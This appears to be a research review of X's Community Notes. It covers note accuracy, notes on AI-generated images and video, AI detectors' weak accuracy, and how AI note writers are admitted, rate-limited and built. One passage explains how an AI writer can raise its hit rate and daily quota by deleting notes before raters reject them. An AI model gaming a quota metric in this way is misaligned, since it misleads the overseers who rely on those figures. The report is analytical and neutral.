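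With a sample of 205 notes, the true figure for that year's vaccine notes could be anywhere between about 94% and 99% because of chance alone. The bigger limitation is that the sample covered only notes on COVID-19 vaccination, which made up 657 of the 45,783 notes from the period, or 1.4%, as Precision Vaccinations' *X Accurately Corrects Vaccine Misinformation by 97%* reports. About half of the sampled notes dealt with supposed side effects and more than a third with conspiracy theories. By 2023, a contributor could answer most such claims from published studies. Contributors have no comparable studies to draw on when writing about a bombing an hour earlier or what a politician meant, so the 97% figure may not apply to those notes.

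Evidence from other subjects is thinner and slightly less favorable. De la Fuente and colleagues graded the 50 notes with the most helpful ratings in their data. More than three-quarters were clear, answered the post's claim and gave important context, but only 64% fully met the standard for reliable sources. They also found dozens of references to Kremlin-affiliated sites, including RT and Sputnik, among notes that X had shown. That is few among tens of thousands of notes, but it means that approval from both sides doesn't guarantee a reliable source.

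A note can also be accurate but pointless. In the Election Day sample, a third of the 24 notes shown were on posts with no checkable claim, such as Barack Obama's prediction about the result.

The vote does stop some false notes. In October 2025, a contributor proposed a note saying that an MSNBC clip of a large crowd in Boston was from 2017. The note was wrong, and X never showed it. Columbia Journalism Review reports that screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and that Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared. Sofia Rubinson, an editor at NewsGuard, said that X had shown false notes before, but that this was the first one she could remember spreading before raters had finished rating it.

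### Whether trust depends on agreement

Few divisive claims receive a note, but this may help protect trust in the notes that do appear. De la Fuente and colleagues call this a paradox of consensus. People across the political spectrum seem to trust notes, including some whose own posts have received one, and this may be because X shows a note only when both sides accept it. If X lowered the bar to catch more election falsehoods, each side would see more notes that its own raters had rejected, and might stop trusting the rest.

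This has some support from Twitter's early surveys, in which bridging notes were more persuasive. Drolsbach and colleagues' experiment suggests otherwise, since participants trusted notes mainly for their explanations. If trust depends mainly on explanation, X might be able to show more contested notes with little harm to it. But every note in the experiment had already passed the algorithm, so participants never saw the kind of note that a lower threshold would allow. X could test this by showing accurate but contested notes to a random group of users and measuring whether their trust in other notes falls.

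Even if the defence justifies withholding contested notes, it doesn't justify leaving contested claims uncorrected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that X originally meant notes to complement expert fact-checking. A platform could keep its agreement rule for notes and send claims that divide raters to professional fact-checkers. Some readers would reject those verdicts too, as many people still reject the fact-checks of the 2020 fraud claims despite clear evidence, but they would at least see the evidence next to the claim. TikTok has kept fact-checkers alongside Footnotes, but without public data, outsiders can't tell whether they check the claims that divide its volunteers.

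## Notes on AI-generated images, video and text

On X, AI-generated posts are a growing minority of the misleading posts that contributors write notes about. They spread somewhat further than other misleading posts and get their first note about two hours later. Once a misleading video has a note, raters reach a verdict more often if the video is AI-generated. Real pictures and clips presented in a false context are still far more common than AI-generated ones.

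### How common they are and how far they spread

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 82,076 posts that displayed a note between January 2023 and January 2025. A language model classified each note by whether it described the post as AI-generated, and 6,024 posts (7.3%) had notes that did.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found higher shares of AI-generated media in data that run to January 2026. It covers notes that mention an image or video, whether or not X displayed the note. AI had generated 16.3% of the images and 12.8% of the videos. Another 60.2% of the images and 75.6% of the videos were real but presented in a false context, and most of the rest were edited.

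Part of the gap between the two studies comes from posts without pictures. In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, about 9% of posts with an image and about 9% of posts with a video were AI-generated. The rest of the gap probably exists because Chrysidis and colleagues left out posts whose notes ignore the picture, and because their data include another year in which AI-generated posts became more common. Notes about AI-generated video jumped after the release of the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, though the timing alone doesn't prove that these tools caused the rise.

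Neither study measures how much of the misinformation on X is AI-generated. A fake that fools contributors may get no note, or a note that doesn't mention AI.

The AI-generated posts that displayed a note were more often about entertainment than other misleading posts (about 19% against 10%) and less often about politics (39% against 47%) or health (4% against 11%). The accounts that posted them were newer and had fewer followers on average (about 596,000 against 882,000). A language model rated 77% of the AI-generated posts as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the rest. But Drolsbach and colleagues had told the model that all the posts were misleading, so its ratings don't show how many people the posts fooled.

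AI-generated posts received 15.9% more reposts and 19.3% more likes than other misleading posts, after adjusting for topic, format, follower count and other differences. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common in the most popular 1% of posts each month as among all the images in their data, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common.

Some of this extra spread may come from how posts enter the data. A fake from a small account may get a note only if it spreads widely, while contributors watch prominent accounts more closely. Late notes could also contribute, because people have more time to share the post before a note appears.

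### Whether notes arrive sooner or pass more often

Chrysidis and colleagues compared the three kinds of misleading picture and video, counting only posts on which someone had proposed a note:

| Kind of post | Median wait for first note | Posts with any verdict | Helpful share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, false setting | 9.4 hours | 28.4% | 66.8% |
| Image, edited | 8.5 hours | 30.4% | 70.5% |
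| Image, AI-generated | 11.7 hours | 30.5% | 69.4% |
| Video, false setting | 9.1 hours | 29.5% | 71.1% |
| Video, edited | 9.8 hours | 29.9% | 71.2% |
| Video, AI-generated | 11.3 hours | 36.2% | 81.4% |

AI generation makes little difference to the vote for images but a substantial difference for video. Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough estimate that raters approved a note on 29% of the AI-generated videos, compared with 21% of the videos in a false setting.

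According to the paper's abstract, AI-generated content reaches consensus "more quickly", meaning after fewer notes. AI-generated videos needed an average of 1.26 notes before a note got a verdict, compared with 1.41 for videos in a false setting. The study doesn't report how long raters took.

Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that raters agree more easily because generated videos still contain visible errors and because contributors can cite detection tools. It may also help if fewer AI-generated posts are about politics. In that case, notes on a generated video about a disputed election could do as badly in the vote as notes on any other election post.

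AI-generated posts attract many likes but relatively few replies and reposts. This may be why their first note comes later, since there may be less public argument to alert a contributor.

If an AI-generated video gets its first note after 11.3 hours and raters take another 6.4 hours, the median for videos about health, the note appears almost 18 hours after the post. As a rough estimate, a note that late would prevent less than a tenth of the reposts at the rates given earlier. A video in a false setting would get its note about two hours sooner, which would prevent only slightly more reposts.

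### What a correction has to show

To correct a fabricated picture, a contributor needs evidence of where it came from or signs that AI made it. The strongest evidence is the original upload by someone who says they generated it, or a watermark from the generator. Errors in the picture can also be convincing evidence. Chrysidis and colleagues reproduce a note showing that a picture of a building didn't match satellite images of its supposed location.

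Many contributors instead cite a chatbot's opinion. Grok accounts for 46.8% of the mentions of named AI systems in notes about images, and notes often link to one of its replies. Such opinions are weak evidence. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detection systems on about 21,700 images, half of them AI-generated and half real pictures from posts that presented them in a false context. The most accurate system, GPT-5-mini, was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Grok 4.1 Fast recognised 52.3% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 21.2% of the real ones.

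False alarms matter more when most pictures are not AI-generated. If 163 of 1,000 pictures with proposed notes were AI-generated, as in the study, Grok would at those rates flag about 85 of the 163, but also about 177 of the other 837. Two out of three flagged pictures would then not be AI-generated. This assumes that edited pictures cause as many false alarms as unedited ones.

The detectors also got worse at recognising AI-generated images as the generators improved. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the share Grok recognised fell from 61% to 46%, and the share RINE, a specialised detector, recognised fell from 75% to 39%. The systems judged each image without searching the web, and newer models may do better. The labels used to score their answers came partly from the notes, so some apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the notes.

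A real picture in a false setting needs different evidence. The contributor has to find the original and show when and where it was taken. A reverse image search often does this in minutes, but *XNote* (2026), a collection of 1,088 such posts for testing automated note writers, includes images for which a web search found no other copy. A note that gets the date wrong becomes misinformation itself, like the draft note that dated MSNBC's 2025 footage of a Boston crowd to 2017.

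It usually doesn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Correcting a false claim about a vaccine takes the same evidence either way, and a true claim doesn't become misleading because a chatbot phrased it. Authorship matters when it is part of the claim, for example when a post presents an invented story as the writer's own experience. A contributor then has to show that the person doesn't exist or that the event didn't happen.

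Proving that AI generated a picture of a flood doesn't prove that there was no flood. If a post with an AI-generated picture also makes a claim about the real world, a good note has to address both where the picture came from and whether the claim is true.

This is also why notes are a poor source of information on AI-written text. Drolsbach and colleagues could count such text only when a note mentioned that AI wrote it, and contributors rarely have a reason to mention that. Of the AI-generated posts they found, 12.6% had no attached media, and some of those linked to a picture or video elsewhere.

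### Notes that follow a picture or video

A contributor on X can mark a note as about the image or video itself. X then shows the note on other posts it finds with the same media, so one successful vote can correct many posts. Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images* describes the first version, from 2023, which covered posts with a single image and was open only to contributors with a good record. X later extended it to video, and Social Media Today quotes the company recommending it for edited clips and "AI-generated videos".

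These notes suit generated media particularly well because "AI generated this picture" is true wherever the picture appears. A note saying that a photograph shows a different war is useful only under posts that miscaption it.

Many notes could benefit from matching. In one week of May 2026, X users published 961 English-language posts that received a shown note and were still available, counting a post once per shown note. *Community Notes Across Platforms* classed at least 398 of these (41%) as depending mainly on the attached picture or video.

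Matching systems typically reduce each image to a short numerical fingerprint and treat two images as copies if their fingerprints are close enough. Cropping, mirroring or adding text can change the fingerprint enough to prevent a match. X could accept looser matches, but then notes would appear on some unrelated images. According to The Brew News' *Twitter is testing Community Notes for images*, the company chose at launch to "err on the side of precision" and warned that the system would miss some images that look like matches to a person.

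Generative AI makes it harder to reuse a note on later versions of a picture. Someone who wants to avoid a note doesn't need to alter the old picture, because the same prompt will produce a new one of the same imaginary scene. A system that looks for copies won't match the two, so contributors have to start again with a new note.

ProPublica reviewed 2,000 posts repeating 200 debunked claims about the Israel–Hamas war in 2023. Fewer than 60% of the claims had a note on any post, and only about 20% of the posts had one. Some images and videos had a note in one post and none in another, even though X had announced better matching partway through the period. The figures include claims made in text, so they don't measure how often the matching system fails.

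Both X and Meta use raters to prevent notes from spreading to the wrong posts. X lets AI note writers submit media notes if, in the past 90 days, at least 100 more of their notes were shown than rejected. Such a note appears on matching posts only after raters agree that it would help on all of them. Meta looks for copies only within the same app, so a note on an Instagram video doesn't carry over to the same video on Facebook.

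X's media matching doesn't cover text, where a claim can be reworded each time it is repeated. *Community Notes Across Platforms* tested whether software could recognise these repeats by matching notes from X to posts on Bluesky, another social network. Of 340 text claims, 140 also appeared on Bluesky, and almost half of the matching posts came after X had shown a note. The software found about 70% of the known matches. But in a separate test, about 27% of the matches it proposed were wrong, so people would still need to approve them.

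### What the manipulated-media tag shows

When contributors write a note, they tick the reasons the post is misleading, and one option is manipulated media. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) found that AI note writers ticked it on 39.4% of their notes between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 13.3% for human writers. This was the largest difference for any of the reasons.

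The tag records only the writer's opinion, so it doesn't show that AI is three times as good at finding fakes. An AI note writer submits its tags with the text of the note, as the request format in X's *Create Community Notes* shows. Raters vote on the note as a whole, so they may approve a useful note that has a wrong tag.

The tag also covers more than AI. In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, which predate AI note writers, 61.5% of the AI-generated posts had the tag, compared with 9.2% of the others. But there were far more of the others, so only about 35% of tagged posts were AI-generated.

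Part of the difference between AI and human writers comes from the posts they choose. In Li and Bakker's field test of their own AI note writer, 49.1% of the posts that only their system wrote about contained video, compared with 26.4% of a sample of posts that only people wrote about. Purnell's figure of 13.3% for human notes may also be slightly low for this comparison, because every AI note called its post misleading but only 82.4% of human notes did. If the 13.3% refers to all human notes, the share among those calling a post misleading is about 16%. The gap is still wide, and could come from better detection by the AI writers, too many false alarms or differences in the posts. Distinguishing these explanations would require independently checking which posts were fake in a random sample of tagged posts.

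Li and Bakker's results give little reason to assume that their system detects AI-generated content better than human note writers do. On the usual 0-to-1 rating scale, raters with middling viewpoints scored the system's notes 0.104 higher than human notes overall, but only 0.031 higher on posts about AI-generated content. The second estimate rests on about 70 posts with a note from the system, and its 95% range runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.11, so the true advantage could be zero or as large as on other subjects.

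The comparison also leaves out much of the relevant material. Li and Bakker excluded media notes, which are about the picture itself. They also used a language model to assign each post to a single topic, so a generated video of a battle could count only as a post about war.

Their system had no reverse image search and no access to SynthID, Google's tool for detecting the hidden watermark in content from its own generators. It used GPT-5-mini to decide whether to write a note, and that model recognised only 55% of the AI-generated images in Chrysidis and colleagues' test. When the system skipped a post about AI-generated content for lack of evidence, people went on to write a note 73% of the time, compared with 45% across all the posts it skipped for that reason. Most of those human notes may never have passed the vote, but people often thought they had enough evidence to write about posts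 the system had skipped.

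## How AI note writers are admitted, limited and built

An AI note writer on X must pass an automated test on 50 trial notes before raters see anything it writes. X then lets it submit between 2 and 500 notes a day, depending on how many of its notes raters approve and reject. The admission test checks links, tone and relevance but not accuracy, so raters and any checks the developer has built must catch well-written false notes.

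### Automated notes before the interface

People automated note writing well before September 2025, when X admitted its first official AI writer. The most prolific English-language contributor up to March 2025 seems to have been an automated account that warned people about cryptocurrency scams, according to DDIA's *A Deep Dive into X's Community Notes*. It had submitted more than 43,000 notes, of which X had shown 3.1% (about 1,300).

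Indicator traced the most active note writer to Web3 Antivirus, a cybersecurity start-up. Its founder, Alex Dulub, said the company wanted to help users because X's support and technical teams responded too little to scams. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an account, Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe, that wrote over 50,000 notes about deceptive sites in a year without using the official interface. This is probably the same account that Indicator traced.

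Notes about scams generally pass far more often than 3.1% of the time, so most of the account's notes probably failed because too few people rated them.

X's interface for AI writers is designed to avoid this by directing them to posts that users have questioned and restricting writers whose notes fail. Between the start of September and mid-November 2025, an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote 1,143 notes, more than twice as many as any other contributor (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote just over half of the notes that X displayed, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

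### The admission test and the label

To enrol an AI writer, a developer needs an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and isn't already a Community Notes contributor. The developer doesn't have to show X how the writer works. X had not published its admission criteria when Purnell studied AI writers earlier in 2026, but Miller and colleagues set them out in September.

X checks the writer's 50 most recent submissions in three ways:

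- At least 95% must have working links, so no more than two notes can fail.
- A classifier for harassment and abuse must clear at least 98%, so no more than one note can fail.
- Enough of the notes must do well on ClaimOpinion, a small language model that predicts whether raters will think a note answers the post's claim without adding opinion.

X trained ClaimOpinion on the tags and verdicts that past notes received, and compares its scores for a new writer's notes with its scores for notes X has shown. At least 15 of the writer's 50 notes must score above the 20th percentile of shown notes, and no more than 15 may score below the 5th. This standard is lenient, since in a typical batch of 50 shown notes, about 40 would score above the 20th percentile and only two or three below the 5th. Developers can also run ClaimOpinion before submitting a note, so they can write several drafts and send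 the one that scores best.

Only five of the 65 accounts that began the process failed the ClaimOpinion check. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, and the remaining 47 passed. Of those 47, 32 went on to publish a note for raters, and 19 of the 32 were still active when Miller and colleagues counted.

A note can link to a working page that doesn't support it, and a note free of opinion can still be false. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI-written note that cited ABC News and placed an incident in September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", missing his second term. The admission test isn't designed to catch this kind of mistake, but raters kept the note from being shown.

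Purple text labels a note as AI-generated on the rating form, where raters see it as they vote, and on the note's detail page. In X's public data, AI writers also have their own enrolment code. But only notes submitted through the interface get the label. If someone automates an ordinary account or pastes in a chatbot's answer, the note looks like one written by a person.

### Four feeds of candidate posts

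People can write a note on any post, but AI writers work from four feeds, which X compiles using signs that users doubt a post. The clearest sign is a formal request for a note, and X considers whether the requester's earlier requests led to helpful notes. It also counts indirect signs, such as a reply asking "@grok is this true?"

| Feed | What users have done | Posts a day | Median age of post | Coverage of posts with a shown human note |
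|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | One indirect sign | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

If one person asks Grok about the vaccine video, the post can enter the XXL feed. It moves into the smaller feeds as more people request a note. The smaller feeds therefore contain a higher proportion of posts that deserve a note, but receive them later. The fastest tenth of posts in each feed arrive within nine minutes of publication for the XXL feed and within about two hours for the Small feed.

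New AI writers can use only the Small feed. To use the Large and XL feeds, a writer must have written at least 100 notes, with a hit rate of at least 5% and no more than 10% of its notes rejected. The XXL feed also requires at least 100 more shown notes than rejected ones in the past 90 days.

These rules protect raters from unproven writers, but they also slow new writers down. A typical post gets more than half of its reposts in its first ten hours. Li and Bakker ran their AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026, when AI writers had to wait for enough users to flag a post. On posts where both their system and people wrote notes, 66% of the human notes came first.

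Even the XXL feed omits about a quarter of the posts where X showed a human-written note. AI writers depend on users to question a post, so they help little with falsehoods that nobody questions.

### How many notes a writer may submit

X sets each AI writer's daily limit based on its hit rate (shown notes minus rejected notes, as a share of all counted notes). X calculates the rate over the past 14 days, leaving out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings so that writers aren't penalized for covering obscure posts. It also calculates the rate over the writer's last 100 notes, without that exclusion, and uses the higher rate.

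Suppose a writer submitted 300 notes in the past two weeks, and X excludes 100 of them because they are undecided with fewer than ten ratings. Of the other 200, X showed 30 and raters rejected six, so the hit rate is (30 − 6) / 200, or 12%. If X had counted all 300 notes, the rate would be 8%.

Between 10% and 15%, the limit follows this formula:

> notes per day = 50 + 3,000 × (hit rate − 0.10)

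At 12%, the writer may submit 50 + 3,000 × 0.02 = 110 notes a day. Other parts of the range have different slopes:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 8% | 36 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 12% | 110 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Raising the hit rate from 5% to 10% adds 35 notes to the daily limit, while raising it from 15% to 20% adds 300. Developers who want to write at scale therefore have a strong reason to submit only notes they expect to pass. If all its notes counted, the crypto-scam account's hit rate was at most 3.1%, which would have allowed it about nine notes a day. Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe averaged about 140 notes a day.

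The average hit rate for human notes, again excluding notes with few ratings, is only 1.4%, because people have almost as many notes rejected as shown. An AI writer with that hit rate would get the normal minimum of five notes a day.

X also lowers a writer's daily limit when raters reject many of its recent notes. The limit falls to five notes a day if they rejected at least three of its last five notes that received a verdict, and to two if they rejected at least eight of the last ten. A writer that has submitted fewer than 20 notes may submit ten a day, unless one of these cuts applies. X caps established writers at five times their average daily output over the past 30 days, so they can't suddenly flood the system. A writer that has averaged ten notes a day can submit at most 50, even with a hit rate of 20%.

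A bad note lowers a writer's hit rate less if the writer deletes it before raters reject it. The deleted note still counts in the total, but X doesn't subtract it as a rejection. Suppose X shows 30 of a writer's 200 counted notes and raters would reject ten others. The hit rate would be (30 − 10) / 200, or 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. If the writer deletes six of those ten in time, the rate becomes (30 − 4) / 200, or 13%, which allows 140. Early deletion also saves raters' time, so X has reason to reward it.

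The maximum of 500 notes a day seems to apply to each account rather than each operator. The Community Writer, the AI note writer run by X's staff, has the same quota as other AI writers and runs several accounts. In 28 days in June 2026, it submitted notes on about 38,700 posts, or nearly 1,400 a day, so it must have needed at least three accounts. A single account may not be able to reach 500, because X's developer documentation also lists a limit of 250 note submission requests a day.

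### How the Community Writer works

The Community Writer gets its posts through the same public interface as other AI writers. It first uses the Notable Post Model to choose which posts to attempt. The model predicts whether any writer's note on a post will be shown, based on the post's text, age and engagement, and on the author's followers and history of receiving notes. The Community Writer can then skip posts that too few people will see for a note to collect ten ratings, and false posts on subjects where notes usually don't get the ratings they need to be shown.

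The remaining posts go into queues. The Community Writer works through the smallest feeds and the most promising posts first. Within each queue, it starts with the newest post, so new posts don't have to wait behind a backlog.

Two versions of Grok then research each post separately. Both can search the web and X, open pages and examine images, and can skip the post if it doesn't need a note or they can't find good enough sources. Grok 4.20 works from detailed instructions. CN Grok needs only a short prompt, because X trained it further on Community Notes data to write notes that people find helpful. Its prompt also includes the sources that users suggested most often when they requested a note.

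Outside developers can copy the Community Writer's code, but CN Grok is hard to reproduce because X's terms forbid them from using X's interface or content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model.

Each version of Grok writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion selects the best one from each. The selected drafts then face three filters:

- The Helpfulness Rejector, another specially trained version of Grok, predicts whether raters will approve the note. It is more lenient when users have shown more demand for one.
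- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest shown notes and its 100 latest rejected or deleted ones, to avoid repeating mistakes.
- The Screenshot Rejector compares a post's pictures or video with screenshots of the sources. If the note says that footage is old, a source must contain exactly the same footage.

Of these, the Screenshot Rejector comes closest to checking the evidence. It targets the kind of error in Zesty Walnut Grackle's false note, which dated MSNBC's Boston footage to 2017. If drafts from both versions of Grok pass the filters, the Community Writer submits the one from CN Grok. In June 2026, it could also submit the Grok 4.20 draft on a random 10% of posts.

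If the Community Writer first processed a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try again 45 minutes later, when users may have suggested more sources. It also tries to improve its undecided notes after one hour and after three hours. A fourth filter, the Revision Rejector, blocks revisions that differ too little from the original note.

Miller and colleagues counted how many posts survived each step between 2 and 29 June 2026:

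| Source of posts | Posts | Passed the Notable Post Model | No Community Writer note yet | Draft written | Note submitted | Note shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feed | 11,995 | 11,995 | 8,613 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large feed | 64,627 | 55,840 | 52,091 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL feed | 181,702 | 98,858 | 96,869 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL feed | 682,889 | 116,649 | 116,599 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |
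| Second attempts | 182,143 | 14,253 | 14,253 | 8,353 | 1,117 | 58 |
| Revisions | 37,388 | 36,632 | 0 | 35,993 | 1,363 | 78 |

The same post can appear in several feeds, so adding up the first column could count some posts more than once. Of every 1,000 posts in the XXL feed, about 171 passed the Notable Post Model, 112 got a draft, 13 had a note submitted and between one and two had a note shown. In the Small feed, where the model is switched off, about 17 in 1,000 had a note shown.

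The filters discard most of what the two versions of Grok write. Among posts with a draft, they blocked the drafts for about 72% in the Small feed and 88% in the XXL feed, where the Community Writer sets stricter thresholds. X showed a similar share of the submitted notes in all four feeds, between 7.9% and 10.5%. The strict filtering lets the Community Writer use the largest and earliest feed without lowering its success rate.

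The XXL feed covers 73.4% of the posts on which a human note succeeded, but only 55.8% remain after the Notable Post Model screens them. The model therefore drops about a quarter of the feed's successfully noted posts, though some get another chance when they move into a smaller feed.

After a note is submitted, a deletion model estimates from early ratings whether it is likely to fail. The Community Writer checks for new ratings every 60 seconds, grouped by whether the raters are on the left, in the middle or on the right of the viewpoint line. If the model is very confident, the Community Writer can delete a note after three or four ratings, before it has the five that X needs to reject it. From the fifth rating, the confidence threshold is lower. The model becomes more accurate as ratings accumulate, so the earliest deletions save the most rating time but rest on the weakest evidence.

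### Simpler designs from outside X

Li and Bakker's system handles far fewer posts and makes its reasoning easier to inspect. Grok-4-fast first searches the web and X for evidence. It is instructed to look for sources from across the political spectrum, and for information about the post's author and replies, to reduce the chance of mistaking a joke for a false claim. GPT-5-mini then decides whether a note is justified and writes it. The system dropped 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. Drafts also had to pass checks on their links, length and ClaimOpinion score.

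One model gathers the evidence and another writes the note, so researchers can see whether a mistake came from the search or the writing. The system doesn't look at existing notes or ratings, so it can't copy a human note. It submitted 1,614 notes in three months, about 18 a day, and the budget for running the models determined the total.

Nathan Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes the system that wrote the first AI note X displayed. Perplexity, an AI search service, researched the post, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the note. Claude then read the linked page to check that it supported the note, because language models often invent links or cite pages that don't contain the claimed fact. This check is stricter than X's admission test, which requires only that links work.

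Young also found that the system tended to deny that something had happened after retrieving only a few search results. When rumours spread that Trump had died, for example, it would be better for a note to state that he "was seen golfing on August 29, 2025", and link to the report, than to call the rumours false, because the source supports that statement whatever happened afterwards. Young therefore added a filter requiring notes to describe what did happen, and others to screen out sarcastic posts and trivial corrections.

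### Collaborative Notes

In February 2026, X began testing Collaborative Notes. When a top writer requests a note, the AI model Grok drafts one, and contributors can rate the draft or suggest changes, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, told Engadget that X might extend the feedback process to other AI writers if it worked well.

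Automatic checks screen each draft for spam, odd style and signs of inaccuracy before contributors see it. If a draft fails, Grok can try up to ten more times. Once contributors can see a draft, the system checks whether the story has changed and whether a suggestion would make a meaningful difference. It readily replaces a rejected version but seldom changes one that is already shown, unless the note turns out to be inaccurate. X treats each new version as a separate note.

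*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions X had produced by 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts. About 40% of suggestions challenged a factual claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Almost half of the suggestions contained nothing others could check. Grok adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31.3% of those about wording or format, but only 1.2% of those that made a moral or personal judgement. Nearly 5% of suggestions objected to using AI for notes.

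On average, both the last version and the best version of a note scored higher than the first. In 285 revisions that adopted a suggestion, challenging a claim was associated with an extra gain of 0.085, about a fifth of the 0.40 that a note generally needs. But some of the improvement may be due to chance. The system replaces rejected versions most readily, and a version that scored badly through bad luck will tend to be followed by a higher-scoring one even if the revision adds nothing. Comparing these revisions with ones that Grok made without suggestions would help to separate chance from real improvement.

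X showed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. If the 1.8% counts every version separately, no more than about 3% of the posts got a shown collaborative note. The median collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions, half as many as a single version usually needs to be shown. When a note had at least two versions, only 40.9% of the people who rated the first also rated the second.

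De and colleagues suggest carrying over some information from ratings of a note's old version to the new one, using people who rated both to estimate how opinion has changed. They also suggest notifying earlier raters when a draft changes. A higher success rate for collaborative notes would be valuable because 76.5% of posts with one had no other proposed note.

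## How machine-written notes compare with human ones

Raters like AI-written notes slightly better than human-written notes on the same posts, and tend to find them better sourced and less argumentative. Across the platform, X shows AI notes about twice as often as human ones, but much of that gap probably comes from differences in the posts they address. AI can write a note sooner, but raters then take about as long to reach a verdict as they do on a human note. The most common complaint in negative ratings of AI notes is that the post didn't need a note.

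Before X opened its interface to AI writers, researchers could test machine-written notes only offline. Miller and colleagues describe one forerunner, Supernotes (2025), which merges the notes people have proposed on a post into a single better note. Its developers tested it on recruited participants, but Li and Bakker point out that people in such tests may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly.

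Three studies have since compared AI and human notes on X itself:

| Study | Period | AI notes | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 1,614 from their own writer | 1,332 human notes on the same posts | X showed 13.1% of AI notes and 18.0% of human notes |
| Purnell | September 2025 to March 2026 | 31,464 from 24 accounts | About 392,000 other notes | X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of the others |
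| Miller and colleagues | June 2026 | The Community Writer's notes | Top human writers, all human writers and other AI writers | The Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of shown notes |

None of them checked the notes against evidence, so they measure raters' approval and not accuracy.

### Notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people to work with. Their AI writer covered 1,597 posts, and people had also written notes on 814 of them. Raters of every political leaning approved of the AI notes more often:

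| Raters' viewpoint | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Middle | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

These averages count every note equally, however many ratings it had. Li and Bakker also fitted a model to the individual ratings, allowing for differences between notes and for how generous each rater is. On X's 0-to-1 rating scale, the model gives the AI notes this advantage:

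> AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × rater's viewpoint factor − 0.190 × (rater's viewpoint factor)²

The advantage of AI-written notes is about 0.10 for a rater in the middle or at −0.5 on the left, but only 0.01 for a rater at +0.5 on the right. Beyond about +0.55, the fitted curve favours human notes, though this result is tentative because a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends. A simpler version of the model, which sorts raters into three groups, also puts the advantage on the right at about 0.01. Because a note generally needs support from both sides, extra approval from the left and middle helps it less than the averages suggest.

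X still showed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones. It also rejected a smaller share (1.1% against 4.1%), so more of the AI notes stayed undecided. The main reason seems to be that most of the human notes came first on posts with both kinds of note. Raters see early notes for longer and in more prominent positions, and the human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes. The algorithm penalises notes with few ratings, so a late note can score lower than an equally good early one.

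To compare the notes on equal terms, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post. If 40 people rated a post's human note, 15 rated its AI note and eight rated both, only those eight people's ratings would count. They then ran X's scoring method on the remaining 13,721 ratings, which covered 1,674 notes on 663 posts.

The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. After adjusting for differences between posts, the AI notes led by 0.019. That lead is unlikely to be chance, but it is small compared with the 0.40 a note generally needs to be displayed. Only about 2% of either kind would have qualified, because the average note had just eight ratings left. The analysis therefore can't show whether the lead would get more AI notes displayed.

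The people who rated every note resembled other raters in their politics and in how generously they rated, but the data don't show which note they read first. Someone who has just learned from a human note that a photograph is old might find the AI note more convincing, or find it redundant.

A second check compared notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. X showed 21.6% of the 190 AI notes and 22.8% of the 215 human notes, and both kinds had a similar number of ratings. The AI notes' deficit almost vanished in this comparison, but the sample is small enough that a real difference of several percentage points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

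When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating in 71.0% of cases. They preferred the AI note in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. The two kinds of note therefore seem close in quality, though raters slightly preferred those from this particular AI writer.

### Why AI notes do better across the platform

Purnell's study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, covers all 423,915 notes in X's data for the study period. AI notes did better than human notes on every broad outcome. X showed AI notes at twice the rate of human notes, and raters rejected 2.3% of AI notes and 4.1% of human ones. AI notes also did better on divisive subjects. X showed 15.8% of AI notes about politics, compared with 5.7% of human ones, and 13.2% of AI notes about war and conflict, compared with 7.1% of human ones.

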